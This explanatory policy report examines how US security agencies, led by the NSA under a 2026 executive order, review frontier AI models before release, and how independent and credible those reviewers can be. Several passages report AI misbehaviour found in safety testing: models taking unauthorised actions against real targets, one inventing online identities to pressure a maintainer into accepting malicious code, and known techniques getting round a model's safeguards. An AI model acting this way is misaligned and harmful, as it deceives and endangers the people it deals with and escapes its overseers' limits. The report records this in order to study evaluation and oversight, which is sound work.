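# Independence in security agencies' reviews of AI models

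## How security agencies came to review AI models

The United States government tests some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models before their developers release them to the public. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) has had the central role in deciding which models need testing. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and defends the computer systems that the military and intelligence services rely on. Companies choose whether to submit their models, and the White House has not published most of the rules. The agencies also buy and use AI models, and they depend on the companies for access to unreleased models and for much of the technical knowledge needed to test them. This arrangement has raised doubts about how independent the agencies can be as reviewers.

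A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the term is relative. The models it covers therefore change with every major release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field in the United States. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

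A pre-release evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before it becomes widely available. To find dangerous abilities, testers give the model tasks that a criminal or a hostile state might want done, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets. They often switch off the filters that normally block such requests, to learn what the model could do for someone who got round them. To test the safeguards, they leave the filters on and try to defeat them.

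In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published results that illustrate what ability tests can find. The institute had given Anthropic and OpenAI models internet access and turned off key safety filters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reported that the models took unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, a model invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

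### Why software flaws brought in the NSA

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider take control of the machine that runs the program. Finding such a flaw and writing code that exploits it used to take scarce experts a long time. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it could do both. Models of this kind can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and the danger, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, is that attackers learn of easy targets faster than defenders can fix them. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 40 organisations, the NSA reportedly among them, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). By June about 150 had it. Anthropic hoped they would repair their software before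 others found the same flaws. Other developers have since released models with similar abilities.

There is a reasonable case for involving a security agency at this point. A civilian laboratory can measure how often a model succeeds at a hacking exercise, but it is harder to judge whether that success would matter against real networks without knowing how those networks are defended and what hostile states can already do. The NSA has that knowledge, much of which is classified. But this case covers only hacking. Evaluators also worry about help with biological or chemical weapons and about models that escape their developers' control, and the NSA's traditional work does not make it the obvious judge of either.

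### From voluntary agreements to an executive order

Government testing began in a civilian department, Commerce, which created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two gaps in these agreements: they did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they left out the other frontier developers.

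In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. The focus areas NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March 2026 include support for the adoption of AI across the US economy and of US AI abroad, alongside secure deployment and protection from adversaries. The centre nonetheless continued testing and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

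In May 2026, with Mythos on officials' minds, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the agreements provide for evaluations before and after release, and for related research. The Commerce Department had already renegotiated the 2024 agreements to fit the new administration's AI policy, so five developers now had agreements with CAISI. Chris Fall, the centre's director at the time, said when introducing the new agreements, "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI". The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews could influence when and how a model came out.

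Meanwhile, the White House was drafting a more formal arrangement. An early version of the executive order would have given the government 90 days of access to models before release. President Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who had reportedly led the opposition to the longer period, said the change would let companies comply without delaying their releases. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

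### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of Defense through the NSA's director, and the Department of Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up two things.

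The departments must produce a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold on it. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of Defense. Read strictly, this wording gives the director the final decision on where the threshold lies, but most commentary takes it to cover the decision on each model as well. The Commerce Department contributes to the benchmark's design through NIST, but the director is not required to consult it about the determination, even though its own centre had more experience of agreements with developers than anyone else in government.

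The other is a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as power grid operators or banks that want to find their own weaknesses early. The company and the government choose these partners together. The law firm Fenwick explains in its guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, that the public may wait much longer than a month because the 30 days run before the partners receive the model.

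Under a final clause, nothing in the section may be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The president probably had little choice about this, since according to Just Security, a law and policy journal, he could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The order gives reviewers access to the model, but Section 3 contains no provision for what happens if they find something alarming.

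Companies can therefore choose whether to hand over a model, but they cannot refuse designation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, and the departments share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how the NSA reached its view. However, the NSA can hardly run its benchmark on an unreleased model that nobody in government has, so a company that stays away can probably delay designation until release, though it cannot prevent it after that.

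The order attaches no obligation to designation, but whether companies feel free to refuse the next step depends on what else the government might do to them. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and a broad launch had to wait for approval in July. OpenAI complied but said it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. Both episodes came before the framework was ready, so they are better evidence of the pressure officials can apply outside it than of how the framework works.

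### Who does what

The duties of the main bodies under the order overlap a good deal:

| Body | Part in selecting and reviewing models | Other duties under the order |
|---|---|---|
| NSA (Department of Defense) | Helps lead work on the benchmark and framework; its director makes the determination | Advises the Treasury on the clearinghouse for software flaws |
| CISA (Department of Homeland Security) | Helps lead work on the benchmark and framework; advises the NSA's director | Issues security directives to civilian agencies; helps agencies, states and infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered models |
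| Treasury | Helps lead work on the benchmark and framework | Runs the clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for flaws and their repair |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Advises the lead departments and the NSA's director | Advises on the directives, the clearinghouse and grants |
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Has no named role; NIST's director advises the lead departments | None; tests models under its own agreements |

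The order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it leaves open which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. CAISI has the agreements and the testing experience but is very small. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 but dismissed him within days. His replacement, Fall, resigned after a few months, and NIST's director has since been acting director.

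In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the plan from a report by the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By then CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* covers the order.

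### How far the framework is operating

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials explained the final version to a wider group of companies, but they did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them.

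According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two terms. Reviewers come from several parts of the administration, so no single agency is responsible for the outcome. The models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees" have limited access during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would restrict companies considerably, since they often use new models internally before release. Officials also asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Reviewers therefore see roughly what customers will get, but at the stage when a developer has the strongest reasons not to change anything.

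The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can download and modify them. Section 3 of the order does not require this exclusion. One practical reason for it may be that nobody can recall a model once copies are in circulation, though that is also a reason to test such models before release. The exclusion covers the Chinese models that most worry Washington, which a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach anyway, but it also covers American models. On the day officials explained the exclusion to companies, Cairncross told a cybersecurity conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. Nolan reported that companies working with open weights are unsure whether they could submit their models at all. Some people argue that the exclusion could hurt these companies by pushing customers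 towards closed models with apparent government approval. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials said at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

It is unclear how much reviewing now takes place under these rules. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way, which suggests that the August documents mostly formalised existing practice. A lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, produced 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to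 it. There is no public list of designated models or of companies that have submitted models.

The latest detailed account, an Associated Press report of 8 November, describes no move towards publication. By then, CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, and the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations. In September, Trump had asked leading companies to police themselves under a separate voluntary pact, without explaining how the government would monitor them. In October, he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government. The most senior official for AI now also heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA.

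Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian body in charge of frontier AI, argues that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still need the companies' models and some of their expertise, as CAISI has since 2024, so any reviewer would have to work somewhat closely with the companies. Can reviewers this close to the companies judge them impartially, and if they do, can outsiders have good reason to believe them?

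## What makes an evaluator independent and believable

Auditors also work closely with the organisations they judge, and they have long had rules for staying independent and for giving outsiders reason to believe that they are.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an auditor that works for Congress, sets standards for auditing US government bodies. Its chapter *Independence* defines "independence of mind" as a state of mind free from influences that compromise professional judgment. Other rules call this "independence in fact", meaning that an evaluator is actually free from interests and pressures that would change its findings.

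Independence in appearance is whether an informed outsider has good reason to believe that the evaluator is independent in fact. GAO judges this from the viewpoint of a reasonable person who has the skill and experience to assess the auditor's judgments and who weighs all the relevant facts, including any safeguards. Popular suspicion or trust therefore does not settle the matter. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has a similar test for the auditors of public companies. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which took effect in 2001, ties appearance to the conclusions of a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts. Such tests are hard to apply to the NSA's reviews, which are so secret that hardly anyone outside the government knows the relevant facts.

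The SEC requires auditors to be independent because independence makes audits better and gives investors confidence in them. These goals overlap, but an audit can meet one without the other, because investors can rarely observe an auditor's objectivity and have to infer it from circumstances. The commission quoted a Supreme Court warning that if investors saw the auditor as an advocate for the client, "the value of the audit function itself might well be lost".

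Neither kind of independence guarantees a sound verdict. An evaluator also needs impartiality, which means giving evidence the same weight whichever side it helps. A tester with no link to any company may not be impartial if, for instance, they are convinced that every frontier model is dangerous. GAO lists strong convictions among the threats to independence, but treating them separately is useful because cutting a tester's ties to industry would not remove them. The evaluator also needs competence, the ability to tell dangerous models from safe ones. An evaluator's credibility is how far its verdict justifies an outsider in changing their beliefs, and it depends on independence, impartiality and competence together.

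It also matters whom the evaluator is independent of. GAO requires auditors to be independent of the organisation they audit, but not of whoever ordered the audit. It does list outside interference, such as unreasonable time limits or a power to overrule what the auditor reports, as a threat to independence. An agency could be independent of AI companies and still face pressure from a White House that wants a particular answer.

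### Dependence, conflicts and capture

People often use "capture" for several problems that have different remedies. One is dependence, where a reviewer needs something the reviewed company can withhold, such as access, or the company needs something the reviewer can withhold. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that was about to license a new AI product under terms that forbade any "test or review" of it. The contract would have stopped the school's own experts in AI governance from examining the system. The clause was dropped after last-minute negotiations, so the school may have had more leverage than it realised. This kind of dependence gives a company a way to pressure a reviewer, even if the company never uses it.

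A role conflict arises when one body holds two duties and doing one well gives it a reason to do the other badly. Accounting firms faced this conflict as they sold more consulting to the companies they audited. According to the SEC, consulting and similar services made up about half of the five largest firms' revenue by the end of the 1990s, compared with 13% in 1981. An auditor who challenged a client's accounts could lose the firm a valuable contract. Replacing the people on the audit does not remove the conflict, because the organisation still holds both duties.

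A personal conflict of interest arises when an individual has a private stake in the result, such as shares in the company or the prospect of a job there. GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards* (2024) gives the example of an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme, who should not audit it. GAO has its own staff confirm their independence biweekly. Replacing the person resolves this kind of conflict, provided someone else can do the job.

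Regulatory capture occurs when a public body's decisions are steered toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. The term describes the decisions, whereas dependence and conflicts of interest describe the position of those who make them. An agency could depend on a company, have conflicting duties and employ people with shares in the industry, and still reach the right verdict every time.

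### How an industry can steer its regulator

The economist George Stigler published the best-known account of how industries come to control regulation in 1971. *The theory of economic regulation* argues that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, and that governments do not regulate mainly to protect the public. An industry may want subsidies, price controls or measures against competing products, but above all it wants barriers to new competitors, who would otherwise take a share of whatever it gained. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Stigler also found that in the early 1930s American states set tighter weight limits for lorries where railways carried freight over shorter distances, which is where lorries threatened railways most. Voters put up with such rules because following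 each issue would take more effort than it was worth to them, while the industry had a great deal at stake.

Stigler's theory suggests looking for rules in frontier AI that help the largest developers against their rivals. The exclusion of open-weight models from the voluntary framework may be one, if customers treat a government review as a mark of approval. But the fact that somebody gained from a rule is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some.

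Stigler's theory rests on material interests. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) tries to explain why US bank regulators so often sided with banks before the 2008 financial crisis, even where nobody had offered them anything. He proposes that officials lean toward the views of people whom they see as members of their own group, regard as having higher status, or know socially. He describes a visit to a large bank in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, but they worked for the bank's existing regulator.

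Kwak supports the theory with laboratory research. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more, although the platoons had been formed at random. In another, players offered more money to people with "star" status, which was supposedly based on a trivia quiz but was effectively random. These results show that the tendencies exist, but games played for small sums are weak evidence of how much they would affect an official's decision. Kwak thinks that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined what a regulator did.

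Companies may be able to capture an agency even if its officials have no sympathy for them. US agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that this lets companies overwhelm officials with technical detail. Public interest groups cannot afford to keep up and drop out, which leaves the agency with facts and threats to sue from only one side. Wagner holds that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, or when the companies are not trying to manipulate anyone.

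Her argument draws mainly on pollution rules and only partly fits the review of AI models. The NSA is not writing a rule under these procedures, and outside groups are absent from the start. Reviewers may also have too little information, since the developer knows far more about its model than they do. Still, an official who has 30 days and only the developer's explanation of how a model works might accept that explanation without wanting to please the company.

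### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture too easily. Their own definition is narrow: an industry, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore do three things:

- State what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that others could show the statement to be wrong.
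- Show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest.
- Show that the industry deliberately worked for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Engstrom (2013) likewise stresses that a charge of capture depends on a difficult judgment about what would have happened otherwise.

An agency's closeness to an industry does not by itself prove that the industry has captured it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it grew older. Writers have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested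 observer expected. They compare such evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son just before the father's murder, which gives investigators a reason to look at the son but is not enough to convict him.

The White House's decision to cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30 shows how hard the test for capture is to meet. Developers plainly benefited. Whether the public lost is debatable, because a longer review might have found more risks but could also have delayed American releases. Calling this capture would also require evidence that the companies sought to shorten the period and that their efforts, rather than the White House's own views, strongly influenced the decision.

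New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss's best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, but even there they find proof of the airlines' role hard to find. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests making the public interest easier to identify by taking it from the statutes Congress has passed. That method is not available for the NSA's reviews, because they rest on an executive order.

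Requiring intent also excludes unplanned capture, which Wagner considers possible. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are far more common. That seems a sensible rule for accusing an agency but a poor one for deciding on safeguards, which have to be in place before anyone can know whether they were needed. GAO's standards require auditors to deal with a serious threat to their independence without waiting for proof that it has changed a finding. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested whether such rules work.

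### How much a verdict should change an outsider's mind

Outsiders who doubt how an evaluator reached its verdict rarely have proof of bias. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much less they should rely on the verdict because of that doubt. The figures here are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that an honest evaluator flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It therefore clears 20% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. To find the risk that remains after a "clear" verdict, divide the share of models that are both dangerous and cleared by the share of all models that the evaluator clears:

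P(dangerous | clear) = (0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%

If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and 800 are safe, the honest evaluator flags 160 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, and clears the other 40 dangerous models and 720 safe ones. An evaluator that suppresses half its adverse findings, chosen at random, clears another 80 dangerous models and 40 safe ones. Outsiders who think the evaluator is equally likely to be honest or to suppress findings this way should average the two sets of numbers. An evaluator with the opposite bias reports half its clear results as adverse, so it flags another 20 dangerous models and 360 safe ones.

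| Evaluator | Verdict | Dangerous models with this verdict | Safe models with this verdict | Risk after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, and known to be | Clear | 40 | 720 | 40 / 760 ≈ 5% |
| Known to suppress half its adverse findings | Clear | 40 + 80 = 120 | 720 + 40 = 760 | 120 / 880 ≈ 14% |
| Even odds that it suppresses half | Clear | (40 + 120) / 2 = 80 | (720 + 760) / 2 = 740 | 80 / 820 ≈ 10% |
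| Honest, and known to be | Adverse | 160 | 80 | 160 / 240 ≈ 67% |
| Known to turn half its clear results into adverse ones | Adverse | 160 + 20 = 180 | 80 + 360 = 440 | 180 / 620 ≈ 29% |

An evaluator may be honest even though outsiders think there is a 50% chance that it suppresses half its adverse findings. Even if its tests and verdicts are identical to those of a trusted evaluator, outsiders would estimate the risk after a "clear" verdict at 10% instead of 5%. A hospital willing to use a model only if the risk were below 7% would then hold back, though it would have gone ahead if it had trusted the evaluator. The agency's own staff, who know that they suppressed nothing, could reasonably act on 5%, so they and the hospital would disagree without either making a mistake. Doubt about an evaluator's independence therefore makes its verdicts less informative to outsiders even when it is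 honest. More honesty would not fix this, so the evaluator has to give outsiders something they can check.

A biased evaluator can still be useful. Even if outsiders know it suppresses half its adverse findings, a "clear" verdict lowers their estimate of the risk from 20% to 14%. Carpenter and Moss make a comparable point about regulation. Under what they call weak capture, industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but does not eliminate it, whereas under strong capture the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or completely replaced. In their book's conclusion, they write that most regulatory systems, and perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that strong capture is probably far less common.

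Bias also mainly reduces the reliability of the verdicts it favours. When an evaluator that suppresses half its adverse findings does flag a model, that model still has a 67% chance of being dangerous, because 80 of the 120 models it flags are dangerous. This assumes the suppression is random. An agency that buried its most serious findings first would leave outsiders worse informed.

An agency might be biased toward adverse verdicts if it feared blame for missing a danger, or if officials wanted leverage over a company. Customers would then have much less reason to believe its warnings. An adverse verdict from an honest evaluator raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 67%. If the evaluator turns half its clear results into adverse ones, the same verdict raises the estimate only to about 29%, and some customers would reasonably keep using a model that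 is in fact dangerous.

### Two hard cases

A group of volunteers could take no money from companies or the government and publish everything they do, but still be bad at testing. If they flag 30% of dangerous models and 25% of safe ones, they clear 140 dangerous models and 600 safe ones out of the 1,000, so a model they clear still has about a 19% chance (140 / 740) of being dangerous. The volunteers are independent in fact and in appearance, but their verdict has almost no credibility. Outsiders would learn more from the skilled evaluator that suppresses half its adverse findings. That evaluator would have to suppress about nine-tenths of them before its "clear" verdict became as uninformative as the volunteers'. A policy that excluded everyone with industry experience could therefore make verdicts less credible if it also excluded most of the people who know how to test.

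An expert with ties to the developer is harder to judge. Suppose an engineer designed a developer's safety tests, left for a government agency, and now leads its review of the developer's next model while still holding the company's shares. GAO's standards would treat both the shares and her recent job as threats to her independence, the job because she would be judging work she had helped produce. Selling the shares would remove only the first threat. She may still know better than anyone where the tests are weak, and she might be harder on her former employer than a stranger would be. Nobody can tell from her career alone whether she is independent in fact, though studies of people who move between regulators and industry give some idea of how often such moves matter. But she lacks independence in appearance, because an informed outsider would have good reason to doubt her.

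GAO's standards do not require an agency to entirely exclude an engineer who has ties to the developer. An auditor from outside the team can review the work, or another organisation can repeat part of it. The agency could also have the engineer design the tests and explain the results, and leave the verdict to a colleague with no such ties. But that colleague would have to know enough to disagree with the engineer, and an agency short of experts may have nobody who does.

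## What agencies and AI companies need from each other

An agency short of experts will usually turn to staff at the company that built the model, because they know it best. Developers need things from the government too, so how freely a reviewer can criticise a company depends partly on which side would lose more from a quarrel.

### What the agencies need

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so nobody can test it before release without the developer's consent. Executive Order 14409 makes access for such testing subject to "nondisclosure requirements", among other protections for the company. The text in the Federal Register does not specify who sets these terms or whether they cover the reviewers' findings, so an agency could agree in advance to keep its findings confidential.

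Reviewers also need explanations from the developer. When a model fails a hacking test, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not know how to bring it out. The developer knows which instructions and software tools get the best performance, what data the model learned from, and how earlier versions behaved.

The Pentagon's contracts include this reliance. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Under contracts from 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI forecast the risks that their own future models might pose, because they have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts so far have offered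 little evidence and have favoured risks that suit them, such as an arms race. Testers can still use a developer's warnings about its own model to decide where to look, but they can conclude very little when the developer doesn't mention a risk.

Companies also own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). These figures cover the whole private sector, so they overstate the frontier developers' share. But outside testers do rely on those developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, receives early access from OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from the companies it works with.

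The agencies also want the models for their own work. More than 1.3 million Defense Department staff used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, in its first five months, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The NSA reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos. Toh and Mullins argue in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the military mostly rents its AI and so has limited capacity to oversee it. They trace this to decades of outsourcing, during which the government gave up much of its ability to develop and maintain technology.

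### What the companies get

The main deals whose existence is public are these:

| Deal | Companies | Price | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon prototype contracts, June and July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Up to $200 million each | Two years; prototypes for combat, intelligence and logistics; exchange of information and advice |
| OneGov deals, August and September 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | $1, $1, $0.47 and $0.42 per agency | Introductory prices lasting between 12 and 18 months |
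| OpenAI's contract amendment, February 2026 | OpenAI | Not public | Use on classified networks; company engineers may work alongside military units |
| Classified network agreements, May 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | Not public | "Lawful operational use" on secret and top-secret networks |

The Pentagon's contracts are small for the largest developers. OpenAI had annualised revenue of $10 billion in mid-2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). A contract that paid its full $200 million over two years would have added about 1% a year to that. The four contracts would total $800 million only if the Pentagon used every option, and that is still less than a thousandth of its annual budget of roughly $1 trillion.

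The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged the OneGov deals. The deals bring the companies almost no money, but presumably help them by getting officials used to their products before prices go up. xAI had already joined the GSA's general catalogue in July 2025. Mathews (2025) reported that this would let every federal agency buy xAI's products.

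The 2026 agreements are harder to judge. Some companies in the May group were still finalising their terms when the Pentagon announced it, and the Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay any of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defence secretary for the full contracts and for an explanation of why the department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress no details beyond the permission for lawful use.

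These contracts also give the companies information and influence. All four developers in the 2025 group advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. The Pentagon may brief them on military missions and threats, and share datasets for measuring how well models do military tasks. These datasets are separate from the NSA's classified benchmark, and a different office in the same department awarded the contracts. But a developer that saw a reviewer's test questions in advance could train its model to do well on them, so the datasets shared with developers need to stay separate from the questions used in reviews.

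Companies need some things from the government that they cannot buy. They cannot sell to users of classified networks until officials approve their systems for those networks. They may also need permission to export a model, as Anthropic did under the controls imposed in June. The government's goodwill matters too. In August, technology companies were proposing safety measures to the White House partly "to keep federal contracts flowing", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

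### Why a voluntary reviewer might go easy

If a company can refuse to submit its next model for review, an agency has a reason not to upset it over the current one. Even an agency that cared only about public safety could reason this way, since losing access would stop it from finding dangers in later models.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how. Suppose that an agency expects to review five more models from a developer and values each review at 8 points of public benefit, so future access is worth 40 points. It has found a serious weakness in the current model. Pressing the company privately to fix the weakness is worth 7 points, and publishing the finding as well is worth another 3, because customers can then protect themselves. A step makes sense if its benefit exceeds the access it puts at risk:

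benefit of the step > added chance of losing access × value of future access

Private pressure is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the company leaves by less than 17.5 percentage points (7 / 40). For publication, the limit is 7.5 points (3 / 40). A fairly small risk of losing the company is enough to keep the finding private, and a larger one would make the agency drop the finding altogether. The more the agency values continued access, the smaller the threat a company needs to influence it. If the agency expected ten more reviews instead of five, for example, both limits would halve.

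The company can also put pressure on the reviewer without threatening to leave. It could hand over the next model later, allow less computing time or answer questions more slowly. The reviewer would find it hard to tell this from ordinary delay, and outsiders would probably never learn of it.

Companies have their own reasons to stay. Leaving would look bad to customers if rivals remained and could lose the company contracts. It would also strengthen the case for compulsory testing, since legislators could no longer assume that developers will cooperate. A developer should leave only if it expects the findings to hurt it more than leaving would.

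Companies rarely appear to withdraw from voluntary testing. In November 2024, the US and British AI safety institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which publicly known techniques got round the model's safeguards in most cases. Anthropic went on working with both institutes. Dependence on voluntary access also does not always silence a reviewer. The British institute relies on such access and still publishes unflattering results, such as the unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models that it reported in August 2026.

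The largest American developers currently seem to need the government's goodwill more than the government needs any one of them. By August 2026, the administration had tried to ban Anthropic from government work and had restricted its exports, yet the company still commented on the draft framework for reviewing models. OpenAI complied when the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. No frontier developer is publicly known to have withdrawn from testing because of a harsh finding.

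The lack of withdrawals does not prove that the reviews are frank, because reviewers may have kept companies from withdrawing by softening their findings. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, which could be due to worry about losing access but could equally be due to orders from the White House. Its published evaluation of DeepSeek does not settle the question either, because DeepSeek's models are free to download and CAISI had no access to lose by criticising them.

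### What it cost the Pentagon to drop Claude

An agency that uses a model also has to consider how it would manage without that model. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how long it can take to drop a supplier. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model used in the military's classified systems, mostly through Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets. Anthropic would not permit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

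Even before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, a senior official admitted that there would have to be an "orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he allowed six months for the handover. An appeals court upheld the supply-chain decision in September. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) quoted Hegseth's promise that the military would "never be held hostage" by technology companies.

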